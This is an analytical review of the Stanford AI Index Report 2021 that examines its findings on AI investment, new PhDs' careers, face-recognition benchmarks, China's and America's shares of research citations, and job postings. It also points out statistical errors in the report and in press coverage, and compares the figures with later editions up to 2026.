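# The Stanford AI Index Report 2021: its findings on investment, research, ethics and diversity

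## What the 2021 report was and how it was made

The AI Index is a yearly report of data on artificial intelligence (AI). Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) hosts it, and the idea came from the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-term Stanford project. The report mostly compiles other organisations' counts of things like papers, job advertisements, investments and degrees, and presents them in charts with short commentary. The fourth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), came out in March 2021 and was the first to cover AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is written for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public, and aims to become the world's "most credible and authoritative source" on AI.

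No edition is dated 2020. In *2021 AI Index Report published*, a notice on the news site AIhub, Smith (2021) lists the earlier editions as 2017, 2018 and 2019. The 2019 edition appeared in December of that year, and the next, dated 2021, came out fifteen months later. The dating can mislead, because most of the data in the 2021 report are for 2019 or 2020. For example, *The 2021 AI Index*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports more AI PhDs choosing industry over academia "in 2021", but the figures behind that statement are for 2019.

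A steering committee of eleven people led the work. Its co-directors were Jack Clark, listed with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Six other members worked at Stanford, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the Index's founding director, Yoav Shoham. The remaining three were Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI and James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute. Daniel Zhang was research manager and editor in chief, and Saurabh Mishra managed the programme.

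### Where the data came from

The report has seven chapters: research and development, technical performance, the economy, education, ethical challenges, diversity, and policy and national strategies. Outside bodies supplied most of the numbers. These are the main ones:

| Supplier | What it supplied | What the data cover |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Peer-reviewed AI papers | The Scopus database: 70 million items from more than 5,000 publishers |
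| Microsoft | Journal and conference papers, citations, patents | Microsoft Academic Graph: more than 225 million publications |
| LinkedIn | AI hiring and skills by country | Members' profiles; under 40% of the workforce in China and India |
| Burning Glass | AI job postings | More than 45,000 online job sites |
| NetBase Quid | Investment in AI | Company records from CapIQ and Crunchbase |
| McKinsey | Companies' use of AI | A survey with 2,395 respondents |
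| Computing Research Association | New PhDs and their jobs | Computing departments in the United States and Canada |

This arrangement gives the report its breadth, but the editors did not control how the data were counted. Three suppliers changed their methods between the 2019 and 2021 editions. Elsevier used an entirely new set of publications, Burning Glass added job sites, and McKinsey changed how it asked about AI adoption. Stanford HAI disclosed all three changes and warned readers not to compare the new job-posting figures with those in the 2019 edition. Some data were too incomplete to use. For example, only 8% of the 2020 patent records named a country or region, so the editors left the comparison of patents by country out of the main text.

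HAI also collected some data itself. Between November 2020 and January 2021 its staff sent a questionnaire on AI teaching to 73 universities, and 18 answered, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), the arXiv copy of the report. (The main text puts the 18 in nine countries; the footnote that names them lists eight.) At these universities, undergraduate courses in building or deploying a practical AI model rose from 102 in the academic year 2016–17 to 207 in 2019–20, and graduate courses from 151 to 214. In its announcement of 3 March 2021, *The 2021 AI Index* (2021), Stanford HAI wrote that colleges and universities were offering "double the AI courses from a few years ago". Only the undergraduate courses doubled; the two levels together grew by 66%. Three quarters of the universities did not reply, and Stanford was one of those that did, so the figures may not apply far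 beyond the respondents.

Two analyses of logical reasoning by computer were also new. Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming tested 15 programs from five years of a competition in Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Kotthoff ran them all on the same 400 problems and the same hardware, so that differences in machine speed would not affect the comparison. The best programs hardly improved from 2016 to 2018 but improved considerably in 2019 and 2020. Christian Suttner, Geoff Sutcliffe and Perrault similarly analyzed automated theorem proving, using a library of over 23,000 problems. By 2020 programs had solved 49.2% of them, and progress had slowed since 2015.

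### What changed after the reader survey

In 2020 the Index's staff asked more than 140 readers in government, industry and academia what they found useful and what should change. The readers wanted more on technical performance, more data on diversity and ethics, and better ways to compare countries. The editors enlarged the technical chapter and did more of its analysis themselves. To help readers compare countries, they collected more economic and publication data by country and added a summary of national AI strategies, which more than 30 countries and regions had published since Canada published its own in 2017.

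The data on diversity and ethics had substantial gaps. In Stanford HAI's announcement, Grosz pointed to the lack of data from universities, scientific societies and companies about who works in AI. Most data on government spending was inconsistently structured and "frequently untrustworthy", according to the same announcement.

The staff also rebuilt the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive website for comparing up to 26 countries on 22 indicators. A country's ranking depends on what the user considers important, which is probably the right design when people disagree about what it means to lead in AI.

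### The nine takeaways

Page 4 of the report condenses it into nine numbered findings. In brief:

1. Drug design and discovery attracted more private AI investment in 2020 than any other area.
2. Most new AI PhDs in North America go into industry.
3. AI systems can produce text, audio and images that people struggle, in some narrow uses, to tell from the real thing.
4. Few new AI PhDs among US residents are African American or Hispanic.
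5. China has overtaken the United States in citations of AI journal papers.
6. Most new AI PhDs come from abroad, and most of those stay in the United States.
7. Surveillance technology is fast, cheap and increasingly widespread.
8. AI ethics lacks benchmarks and consensus.
9. The US Congress is paying far more attention to AI.

### New PhDs: industry jobs and foreign graduates

Both findings about PhD careers come from the Taulbee Survey. Each year the Computing Research Association surveys departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in computer science, computer engineering or information. It asks about their enrolments, degrees, graduates' jobs and faculty salaries. The association divides computer science into 20 specialties, and the AI Index counts two of them, "artificial intelligence/machine learning" and "robotics/vision", as AI.

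In 2010, 44.4% of new AI PhDs went into industry and 42.1% into academia. By 2019, industry's share had risen to 65.7% and academia's had fallen to 23.7%. (The takeaway lists industry's share as 65%, which is truncated rather than rounded.) Stanford HAI's figures of a 48% increase and a 44% drop are relative changes, equivalent to 21.3 and 18.4 percentage points.

The 44% drop in the share of new AI PhDs going into academia does not necessarily mean that fewer people did so, because the specialty was growing. Artificial intelligence and machine learning accounted for 14.2% of new US computer science PhDs in 2010 and 22.8% in 2019. Multiplying the shares suggests that new AI PhDs who went into academia equalled about 6.0% of all new computer science PhDs in 2010 and 5.4% in 2019, a much smaller decline. These figures are rough because the calculation mixes US and North American data.

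Evidence about professors is mixed too. Stanford HAI's announcement correctly noted that they "continued to leave" for companies, but the number of AI faculty who left North American universities for industry fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019. At the 18 universities that answered HAI's questionnaire, the number of tenure-track faculty working mainly on AI grew from 105 to 167 over four academic years. There is stronger evidence of industry's growing role in published research. Nuruddin Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, whose counts the editors reprinted, found that the share of papers from the largest technology firms had risen at all ten major AI conferences they studied. At NeurIPS, one of the biggest, it reached 29% in 2019.

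International students made up 64.3% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2019. The takeaway lists this as "a 4.3% increase from 2018", which may or may not mean percentage points, so the 2018 share could be 60.0% or 61.7%. Of the foreign graduates, 81.8% stayed in the United States and 8.6% took jobs elsewhere, which leaves 9.6% unaccounted for. The 64.3% and 81.8% figures imply that foreign graduates who stayed were a little over half of all new AI PhDs.

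The takeaway's heading refers to "US AI PhD grads", although the 64.3% is a North American figure and the Taulbee Survey includes Canada. "Staying" should also be read cautiously, because departments report what their new graduates do next, which doesn't show how many are still in the country five years later.

### Surveillance technology

The surveillance takeaway names four techniques: image classification, face recognition, video analysis and voice identification. The most detailed evidence is on faces, from the vendor tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In these tests a program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It can fail by rejecting two pictures of one person (a false non-match) or by accepting pictures of two different people (a false match). A stricter threshold reduces false matches at the price of more false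 non-matches, so NIST caps the false matches and then measures the false non-matches. The best programs in 2020 did as follows:

| Photographs | False non-matches per 1,000 | Cap on false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 2.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 2.3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Visa photos | 2.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Visa photos against border photos | 3.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
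| Border photos | 6.4 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Photos "in the wild" | 29.3 | 1 in 100,000 |

Stanford HAI reported that the error rate on mugshots and visa photos had been close to 50% four years earlier, so the progress is very large. But wild photos, which are taken outside controlled conditions, are the most like street camera pictures, and the best program failed on them about 13 times as often as on mugshots. Surveillance also often involves finding one face in a crowd or a large database, which is harder than checking whether two photos match. With one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search through a million faces would turn up about ten wrong people.

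The other three techniques had advanced unevenly. *The 2021 AI Index* reports that the best system on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, named the main object correctly 90.2% of the time in January 2021, up from 63.3% in 2012. The error rate in voice identification had fallen to 0.6% on a set of 6,000 speakers, though accents and larger groups still caused problems. Video recognition was well behind. The top score in 2020 was 42.8% on a test that requires a system to find and name activities in long, unedited footage. That score had more than doubled in five years, and drinking coffee remained the hardest activity to identify.

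The evidence for "cheap" is narrower than the heading suggests. One entrant in a Stanford competition spent about $1,100 training an image classifier to 93% accuracy in October 2017, and by 2020 the cost had fallen to $7.43. These figures exclude cameras, storage and staff. The technical chapter has no count of installed systems to support "increasingly ubiquitous". The takeaway is well supported as a claim about what the technology could do, but much less so as a claim about how widely it was used.

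### Mentions of AI in Congress

According to the ninth takeaway, the 116th Congress (January 2019 to January 2021) was the most AI-focused in history, with more than three times as many mentions of AI in the "congressional record" as the 115th. The chapter summary indicates that these mentions come from legislation, committee reports, and reports by the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts write briefings for members, and not from the *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of debates. Some of the increase may therefore reflect what analysts wrote about AI rather than what legislators did, and the ratio alone doesn't show how much. Neither the takeaway nor the summary gives the underlying counts.

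Stanford HAI added to the confusion when it announced that AI came up "three times more in this Congress than in the previous one". The comparison is between the 116th Congress and the 115th, but by 3 March 2021 the 117th was already two months old.

### The March and November copies

The arXiv copy of the report dates from March 2021, and Stanford's own file dates from November 2021. The takeaways are the same in both. In the chapters on research, technical performance and the economy, the numbers in the running text are also the same, and the revisions are small corrections to wording. For example, the March copy compared the growth of private investment in 2020 with that "in 2019 (5.7%)", which the November file changed to "from 2018 to 2019 (5.7%)".

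Some mistakes remain in both copies. Both describe an ImageNet "error rate" that improved from around 85% to almost 99%, but those numbers are for accuracy. Both also give the fall in US job postings for AI as 8.2%, from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999 in 2020. The correct figure for those totals is 7.6%; dividing the difference by the 2020 total instead of the 2019 total gives 8.2%.

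## Investment in drug discovery, and AI funding and jobs in the pandemic

In 2020 private investors put more than $13.8 billion into the category "Drugs, Cancer, Molecular, Drug Discovery", 4.5 times as much as in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021). This was about a third of the $42.2 billion of private investment in AI startups. Autonomous vehicles came second with $4.5 billion and education technology third with $4.1 billion.

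Drug discovery is the search for molecules that could become medicines, before anyone tests them on patients. Over the past 25 years the pharmaceutical industry has moved from natural sources, such as plants, to screening large numbers of synthetic molecules. Machine learning can help chemists pick the molecules worth testing and plan how to make them. In one approach, researchers write chemical reactions as text and train a model to "translate" the ingredients into the product. In November 2020, the best model's first guess at the product was right 92% of the time on a benchmark drawn from a million reactions in US patents. That would save chemists time, but finding a drug that works takes much more than predicting reactions.

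### How the money was counted

NetBase Quid, the analytics firm behind the investment figures, started with 3.6 million company profiles. Its analysts searched their descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". They kept the roughly 7,500 companies that had received more than $400,000 between 2011 and 2020. A relevance algorithm then cut the list to 7,000. The software linked companies whose descriptions used similar language and grouped them into clusters. The category names look like lists of each cluster's typical words, which would explain a label like "Games, Fans, Gaming, Football".

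This method counts all the money companies raised, including money they didn't spend on AI. If a biotechnology company mentions machine learning on its website and raises $200 million, the whole amount apparently counts as AI investment, even if most of it pays for laboratories and clinical trials. The cluster also seems broader than the takeaway's "drug design and discovery". It could easily include a company that sells AI-based cancer tests, because that company's description would use many of the same words. Counting only companies that use AI to design medicines would therefore give a smaller figure, perhaps much smaller. However, Quid misses deals whose amounts are undisclosed, which lowers the total.

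The appendix has no rule on whether a company can belong to two categories. Clustering software usually puts each company in one group, so there is probably little double counting, but that is a guess about the method.

The AI Index Report 2021 also does not identify the deals behind the rise in drug discovery investment. It does so for two much smaller increases, attributing the one in games to several financing rounds in the United States and South Korea, and the one in education technology to an online education platform in China. The published figures do not show whether a few very large rounds produced the increase in drug discovery or funding rose across the field.

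### The rest of the market

Stanford HAI titled its announcement "Major Growth Despite the Pandemic". Private investment in AI grew by 9.3% in 2020, from about $38.6 billion to $42.2 billion, while investment in drug discovery grew by about $10.7 billion, from $3.1 billion to $13.8 billion. If the categories don't overlap and all belong to the same total, private investment in everything else fell by a fifth, from about $35.5 billion to $28.4 billion.

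Overall private investment grew modestly in 2020 by earlier standards. It had grown by 59.0% between 2017 and 2018, then by 5.7% the year after. The United States received $23.6 billion of the 2020 total, China $9.9 billion and the United Kingdom $1.9 billion.

The number of newly funded companies fell for the third year in a row. Kahn (2021), in *Money is pouring in to A.I.-assisted drug discovery*, a story for *Fortune*, reported fewer than 1,000 startups in 2020, down from more than 4,000 in 2017. Brynjolfsson told Kahn that the fall was a sign of AI maturing and moving from startups into established businesses. He may be right, but the counting rule probably exaggerates the fall. The data include a company only once it has received more than $400,000 in total. A startup that raised its first $200,000 in 2017 had three years to pass that threshold, while one that did so in 2020 had a few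 months at most. Kahn also described the figure as the number of startups that "received funding", but the chart covers only newly funded companies, so it presumably excludes startups raising a second or third round.

### Were mergers and acquisitions the majority?

Total corporate investment, which adds public offerings, mergers and acquisitions, and minority stakes to private investment, rose by 40% to $67.9 billion. Stanford HAI wrote that mergers and acquisitions made up the majority of this total. That cannot be right, because private investment of $42.2 billion is already 62% of the total, which leaves at most $25.7 billion, or 38%, for everything else. The private investment figure also leaves out companies below the $400,000 threshold and those the algorithm dropped, so a fuller count would leave even less room for acquisitions.

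Acquisitions may well have supplied most of the increase, and perhaps that is what the editors meant. The total rose by about $19 billion. Mergers and acquisitions grew by 121.7%, so if they made up all of the remaining $25.7 billion, they added about $14 billion of that rise.

Stanford HAI's *State of AI in 10 Charts* (2021), a summary from the same week, repeated the mistake. Warner also repeated it in *5 takeaways from Stanford's new AI index*, writing in *The National*, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, that acquisitions were the biggest area of activity for investors.

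The editors attributed the surge in acquisitions to the pandemic, which hurt small businesses and encouraged consolidation. Their two examples don't fit this explanation well. Nvidia bought Mellanox, which makes networking equipment, and Capgemini bought Altran, an engineering consultancy. Both buyers announced their deals in 2019, before the pandemic, and neither Mellanox nor Altran was a small business or mainly an AI company.

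### What the pandemic changed

Brynjolfsson told Kahn that the pandemic was "part of what drove" the money into drug discovery. The timing fits, and investors plausibly became more interested in medicine in 2020. However, the figures aren't broken down by disease, and the category's label includes cancer but not viruses or vaccines. Without knowing which companies raised the money, one can't tell how much of the increase was related to COVID-19.

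The evidence on companies' own spending comes from an online survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, conducted from 9 to 19 June 2020. Half of the respondents said the pandemic had not affected their investment in AI, 27% had increased it, and a little under a quarter had decreased it. Increases only slightly outnumbered cuts, although press coverage, including Kahn's, stressed the 27%. Because these figures are shares of respondents, they don't show whether total spending rose. The answers also cover only the first few months of the pandemic, so they can't represent the whole of 2020.

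Respondents in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, and in the car industry, were the most likely to report increased investment in AI. Brynjolfsson told Warner that in healthcare and pharma four times as many people had increased their investments as had decreased them. The survey covers established companies' spending on AI, while the $13.8 billion is what investors put into startups, but the article gives one straight after the other as if they measured the same thing.

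In the same survey, only 15% of respondents in healthcare and pharma said their companies used AI in developing products or services, compared with 21% across all industries and 37% in technology and telecoms. About half of all respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, down from 58% in 2019, though the change in the question makes that comparison unreliable. Mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls fell by 8.5% in 2020.

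#### COVID Moonshot

COVID Moonshot, the report's main example of AI being used to find a COVID-19 drug, involved very little investment of the kind Quid counts. It was an open project to find an antiviral, and scientists around the world submitted molecule designs without being paid or claiming any rights to them. PostEra, an AI startup, used machine learning to judge how easily chemists could make each molecule and to work out the steps for making it.

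More than 2,000 designs arrived in the first week, and in under 48 hours PostEra had planned how to make them. Stanford HAI estimated that human chemists would have needed three to four weeks to do the same. Within four months, 365 contributors had sent in over 10,000 designs. By late August the organisers had enough designs and turned to improving the most promising compounds and preparing for animal tests. In February 2021 they hoped to choose a candidate for clinical trials by the end of March.

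In Moonshot, people designed the molecules, and the software sped up one step between the design and the laboratory. That saved a few useful weeks, but the slow parts of drug development, including animal tests and clinical trials, still lay ahead. Brynjolfsson made a much larger claim to Warner, that AI's faster analysis of protein structures was one reason a vaccine arrived in record time. Moonshot does not support that claim, because it was looking for an antiviral and had not yet produced one.

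### A drop in job postings, reported as a drop in hiring

Stanford HAI's announcement said the United States had seen its "first drop in AI hiring ever", which it took as a sign of "a maturation of the industry". Warner also reported a first decline in hiring. The underlying figures cover AI job postings, which fell by 7.6% in 2020 and also fell as a share of all US job postings. The other five countries in the data, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, had no such fall.

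Job postings and hiring can move in different directions, because a company may advertise a post and never fill it, or hire someone without advertising. LinkedIn's data measure hiring, and Stanford HAI reported that AI hiring grew in 2020 in all 14 countries sampled, including the United States. LinkedIn calculates the rate by counting the members with AI skills or AI jobs who started with a new employer in a given month, and dividing by all its members in that country. It then compares the result with the average month of 2016. By 2020 the rate was 2.2 times the 2016 level on average, and about 3.5 times in Brazil.

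Neither measure is very precise. Burning Glass, which supplied the postings, counts a posting as an AI job if the employer asks for even one skill from a long list that includes lidar, remote sensing and servo motors. LinkedIn relies on the skills members list on their profiles, and its AI group includes "data structures", which most programmers learn. If machine learning becomes fashionable to list, LinkedIn's hiring rate can rise without any change in the jobs.

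"Ever" is also an exaggeration, since the postings data start in 2013 and the report called the fall the first in six years. The report offered two possible explanations, the pandemic and a more mature labour market, but the announcement included only the second. The detailed figures don't settle the cause. The share fell in every group of AI skills, which looks more like a general shock than a shift from one kind of AI work to another. Yet in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, AI's share of postings rose by almost a percentage point, to 2.1%. Stanford HAI's chart summary correctly described a fall in AI's share of job postings and gave both explanations.

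### What later editions changed

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts total corporate AI investment in 2020 at $221.9 billion, more than three times the figure in the 2021 report.

| Investment in 2020 | 2021 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Total corporate investment | $67.9 billion | $221.9 billion |
| Growth of the total from 2019 | 40% | 115% |
| Private investment | $42.2 billion | $73.8 billion |
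| Growth of private investment from 2019 | 9.3% | 27% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | $25.7 billion at most | $39.8 billion |

The higher private figure probably comes from the way the search finds companies. If analysts search current company descriptions, the 2020 total includes funding for a firm that only started calling itself an AI company in 2023. Databases also add some deals late. The 2021 limit of 7,000 companies evidently no longer applies, because the 2026 report counts 8,909 newly funded companies in the United States alone since 2013. A change in the threshold can't explain the higher figure, because Quid now counts companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013, and a stricter rule should lower the total.

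The revised data are stronger evidence than the original data that AI investment grew during the pandemic. Mergers and acquisitions make up 18% of the new total, which confirms that they were not the majority. Minority stakes and public offerings now account for about half of the total, some $108 billion.

Drug discovery is no longer the top category for private AI investment. Quid has changed its categories, so no 2025 figure matches the $13.8 billion exactly, but the nearest equivalents are pharmaceuticals ($10.6 billion) and biotechnology ($4.8 billion). Their total of $15.4 billion is not much more than the 2020 category raised, while private investment in AI as a whole grew to $344.7 billion. Even with the $11.8 billion for medicine and healthcare added, health-related companies received about 8% of the 2025 total, compared with a third for the drug category alone in the original 2020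 figures. Most of the new money went elsewhere, including $143.2 billion to a single category covering AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Education technology, third in 2020, fell to $1.4 billion.

The pattern of more money for fewer startups has also changed. The number of newly funded companies rose by 71% in 2025, to 3,499. Money is still concentrated, but now in very large deals, with 28 funding rounds above $1 billion, including a $40 billion round for OpenAI. The gap between American and Chinese companies has widened too. American companies raised 2.4 times as much private money in 2020, by the original figures, and 23 times as much in 2025. Private investment understates China's spending, however, because Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

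Total corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025. When Stanford HAI introduced Sha Sajadieh's update, *The Jagged Edge of the AI Boom*, in November 2026, it said AI investment had passed $1 trillion. This is probably a figure for a single year, because the yearly totals in the 2026 report, added up from 2013, had already passed $1 trillion in 2022.

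## China's lead over the United States in AI journal citations

In 2020, AI journal papers from China received 20.7% of the world's AI journal citations, compared with 19.8% for papers from the United States and 11.0% for those from the European Union. Stanford HAI made China's lead its fifth takeaway because China had never led in citations before. China had already passed the United States in the number of journal papers, briefly in 2004 and again in 2017.

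### What a citation share measures

A country's citation share is the number of citations its AI journal papers received divided by the number that all AI journal papers received. Microsoft Academic Graph, the database behind the finding, counts citations from papers in every field and country, including a country's citations of its own research. A country that publishes more therefore also produces more potential citations of itself.

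The sample data in the appendix assigns citations to the year the cited paper appeared. If the chart does the same, its 2020 shares count only citations to papers published that year, which had been out for about a year at most. Many influential papers take longer to collect their citations, so the order could still have changed.

Microsoft Academic Graph counts each paper once and divides the credit equally among its authors' countries. In Stanford HAI's example, a paper has two American authors, one Chinese author and one British author, and each country gets a third of the credit.

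Scopus, the Elsevier database behind the report's figures on peer-reviewed papers, gives every country on a paper full credit. A paper from Germany, France and the United States counts once for each of them, once for Europe and once in the world total, so the national figures add up to more than the total. Splitting the credit instead would lower the counts most for countries that often work with others. But a paper by American and Chinese authors alone doesn't affect the gap between the two countries under either rule, because both get half credit or both get full credit. There are many such papers. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), the two countries collaborated on more AI publications from 2010 to 2021 than any other pair.

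China accounted for 22.4% of peer-reviewed AI papers in Scopus in 2019, the European Union for 16.4% and the United States for 14.6%. In Microsoft's journal data, the European Union is behind the United States. The counting rule may partly explain this difference, but Scopus also includes conference papers, and Elsevier identifies AI papers differently, using about 800 search terms and a trained classifier.

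### Citations per paper

China published 18.0% of AI journal papers in 2020, the United States 12.3% and the European Union 8.6%. Dividing each share of citations by the matching share of papers gives 1.15 for China, 1.61 for the United States and 1.28 for the European Union. The average American paper therefore received about 40% more citations than the average Chinese one, but China led in total citations because it published 46% more papers.

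All three ratios are above 1, but they may overstate how far each region exceeds the world average. The regional shares of journal papers add up to only 63.6% because the other papers have no recorded location. Those papers still count in the world total, so if they attract few citations, they raise every region's ratio.

The ratio also doesn't measure quality directly. A few highly cited papers can raise a country's average, and papers in active fields collect more citations than equally good papers in less active ones. Elsevier's "field-weighted citation impact" adjusts for differences between fields by comparing each paper with others of the same year, discipline and format. The report charts this measure by country but doesn't print the values.

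Stanford HAI nevertheless announced that China's AI research had "increased in quality and quantity". One year's citation share can't show that quality increased. Stanford HAI also misdescribed the measure when it wrote that Chinese scholars had citations "in more peer-reviewed journals" than those from any other country. Microsoft counted the citations, not the journals they appeared in. Stanford HAI repeated the sentence in its post on the OECD's AI policy site.

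### Conferences

Unlike researchers in most sciences, AI researchers present much of their best-known work at conferences, which review and publish papers faster than journals do. The United States led in AI conference citations in 2020 with 40.1%, compared with 11.8% for China and 10.9% for the European Union.

The top 20 conferences account for 13.7% of AI conference papers and 47% of the citations. Their papers average about 69 citations each, against 12 at all other conferences. The appendix dates the top 20's 103,000 papers and 7.15 million citations to 2020. That can't be right, because the report's chart never reaches 50,000 AI conference papers in a year, so the figures are presumably totals for all years.

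The fifth takeaway also wrongly states that the United States has had "consistently (and significantly) more AI conference papers" than China over the last decade. Page 30 of the Stanford HAI report shows China passing the United States in 2019. The chapter's highlights refer to "more cited AI conference papers", which fits the citation data. Somebody probably changed the meaning while rewording the highlight.

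In the 2020 data the United States is ahead again, with 19.4% of conference papers to China's 15.2%. The data are incomplete because Microsoft's database did not link some papers to their conferences and may have left them classified as preprints. Data for the top conferences are complete, so the citation shares are probably more reliable than the paper counts.

### Does China's lead survive?

A lead of 0.9 percentage points is small compared with the gaps in the data. About 30% of the journal and conference affiliation records from the past few decades lack a country. If papers without a country received 10% of all journal citations, with three of those ten points going to American papers and two to Chinese papers, the United States would be ahead. These papers could also be mostly Chinese, in which case China's lead would grow.

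The definition of AI is a further problem. The main charts include only papers that Microsoft tagged "artificial intelligence". This left out three quarters of the papers at the 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's leading meetings. The OECD's wider definition adds papers tagged "machine learning", along with the subtopics of both fields. A biology paper that uses machine learning counts under the OECD's definition, but the narrow one includes it only if it also has the AI tag. The appendix repeats the charts with the wider definition on pages 184 to 191:

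| Share of world total, 2020 | China, narrow | US, narrow | China, OECD | US, OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal citations | 20.7% | 19.8% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Journal papers | 18.0% | 12.3% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| Conference citations | 11.8% | 40.1% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Conference papers | 15.2% | 19.4% | 15.0% | 18.9% |

China's lead in journal citations survives, but it shrinks to 0.2 points.

The OECD citation shares look too low. China, the United States and the European Union together have 22% of journal citations under the wider definition and 52% under the narrow one, but their share of papers is about 39% under both. Their share of conference citations is also much lower under the wider definition. Perhaps the editors divided by too large a world total. If so, the error lowers every country's share by the same proportion, and comparisons between countries still hold.

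On that assumption, Chinese and American journal papers received almost the same number of citations per paper under the wider definition, so the 40% American advantage disappears. At conferences, American papers received about 2.7 times as many citations as Chinese ones under both definitions. Stanford HAI described the overall trends as "very similar", which is true of the rankings but not of citations per journal paper. The American lead at conferences is much better supported than China's lead in journals.

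The date when China passed the United States also depends on the definition. In Microsoft's data, China moved ahead in 2017 for journal papers and in 2019 for conference papers. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the date at 2018 for AI research output as CSET defines it. On arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review, China had not caught up by 2020, when American authors posted 11,280 AI papers and Chinese authors 5,440.

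### "Peer nations"

The technology news site VentureBeat (2021) began its story on the report by saying that China had overtaken the United States in the "total number of AI research citations". Omitting the word "journal" makes the claim much broader and almost certainly false. China led by 0.9% of journal citations, while the United States led by 28.3% of conference citations. For China to lead in the two combined, journal papers would need more than 31 times as many citations as conference papers. VentureBeat mentioned the American lead in conference citations later in the story. Analytics Drift's *China Overtakes The US In AI Journal Citation* kept the word "journal" but took the finding as evidence of China's advancement in research.

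Clark, the Index's co-director, went further in Stanford HAI's announcement, saying the analysis of publications showed that the two countries "have become peer nations with one another on AI development" on a variety of dimensions. This is fair for the volume of research but harder to defend for influence, given the conference citations. Publications are also only one part of AI development, and American startups raised more than twice as much private money as Chinese ones in 2020.

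In Scopus, 19.2% of American peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019 had an author at a company, compared with about 6% of Chinese papers, a figure calculated from the report's counts. Government institutions were the second-largest source of Chinese papers after universities, accounting for 15.6%.

Others who compared the two countries at the time still ranked the United States ahead. In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, scored China, the European Union and the United States on 30 measures of talent, research, development, hardware, adoption and data. The United States got 44.2 of the 100 available points, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. The center warned in its update, *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, that China was likely to close the gap eventually.

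### What later editions show

Later editions put China further ahead, but they are hard to compare with the 2021 report because the sources and counting rules changed. In an article on 2021 data, Stanford HAI credited China with 27.5% of AI journal articles, up from 18.0% in the previous year's data, and the United States with 12%. China again led in journal citations. An increase of more than nine points in one year suggests a new data source more than a sudden growth in research.

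The new source was probably CSET, which supplied the publication data for Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report* (2024). CSET's data cover publications in English and Chinese, including preprints, books and theses. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that CSET counts an article with authors in several countries once for each country, as Scopus does, whereas Microsoft split the credit among them. If CSET found more Chinese-language papers than Microsoft did, that alone would raise China's share.

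Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, which summarizes the first chapter of the 2023 edition, reports that China led in journal, conference and preprint publications. The United States still led in citations of conference papers and preprints, though its leads were "slowly eroding". Joint publications by the two countries grew by 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest increase since 2010.

By the 2026 edition, China led in citations overall as well as in publications. Stanford HAI also reported that China had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. This is better evidence of influential Chinese research than the 2020 journal figures, because publishing many ordinary papers doesn't raise a country's count in the top 100.

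Two press accounts of the 2026 edition disagree about China's share of publications. The Next Web (2026) reports 23.2%, while CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) reports 17.8%. The Next Web gives China's share of citations as 20.6%, so Chinese papers would average fewer citations than the world average if the first figure is right, and more if the second is. The two accounts also disagree on China's share of AI patents (69.7% and 74.2%), so one of them may have used figures from an earlier edition.

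Missing country data can make patent shares misleading. The appendix to the 2021 report credited China with 0.4% of AI patents in 2020 and the United States with 3.2%, because so few records named a country. Real growth in Chinese patenting can hardly explain the rise in China's reported share from under 1% to around 70%.

"Peer nations" describes the United States and China better in 2026 than it did in 2021. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, according to CIW. The United States still produced more notable AI models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, according to the Stanford HAI report. The United States also had more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017. That decline could eventually weaken American research, since more than half of new AI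 PhDs in North America in 2019 came from abroad.

### Publishing and conferences in the pandemic

The number of AI journal papers grew by 34.5% in 2020, compared with 19.6% in 2019. AI's share of all journal papers jumped by 0.4 percentage points to 2.2%, after rising by an average of 0.03 points a year over the previous five years. Stanford HAI didn't attribute this to the pandemic, and journals take months to review papers, so researchers must have written many of the 2020 papers before the pandemic began. The jump could also come from a change in how Microsoft collected or tagged papers, although the appendix mentions none.

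In Scopus, AI's share of all peer-reviewed publications rose from 1.3% in 2011 to 3.8% in 2019. The number of AI papers posted on arXiv each year grew from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020.

The pandemic's effect on conferences is clearer. Of the major conferences the report covers, only AAAI met in person in 2020, in February. The others held that year moved online, and total attendance at nine conferences almost doubled, though VentureBeat reported that it had "doubled".

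There is good reason to distrust the 2020 attendance total. The largest figure, 25,719, is for the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), whose organisers let people watch its events online for up to three months. NeurIPS came next with 22,011. Together they make up more than half of the attendance shown for 2020, and IROS alone could account for about half of the increase.

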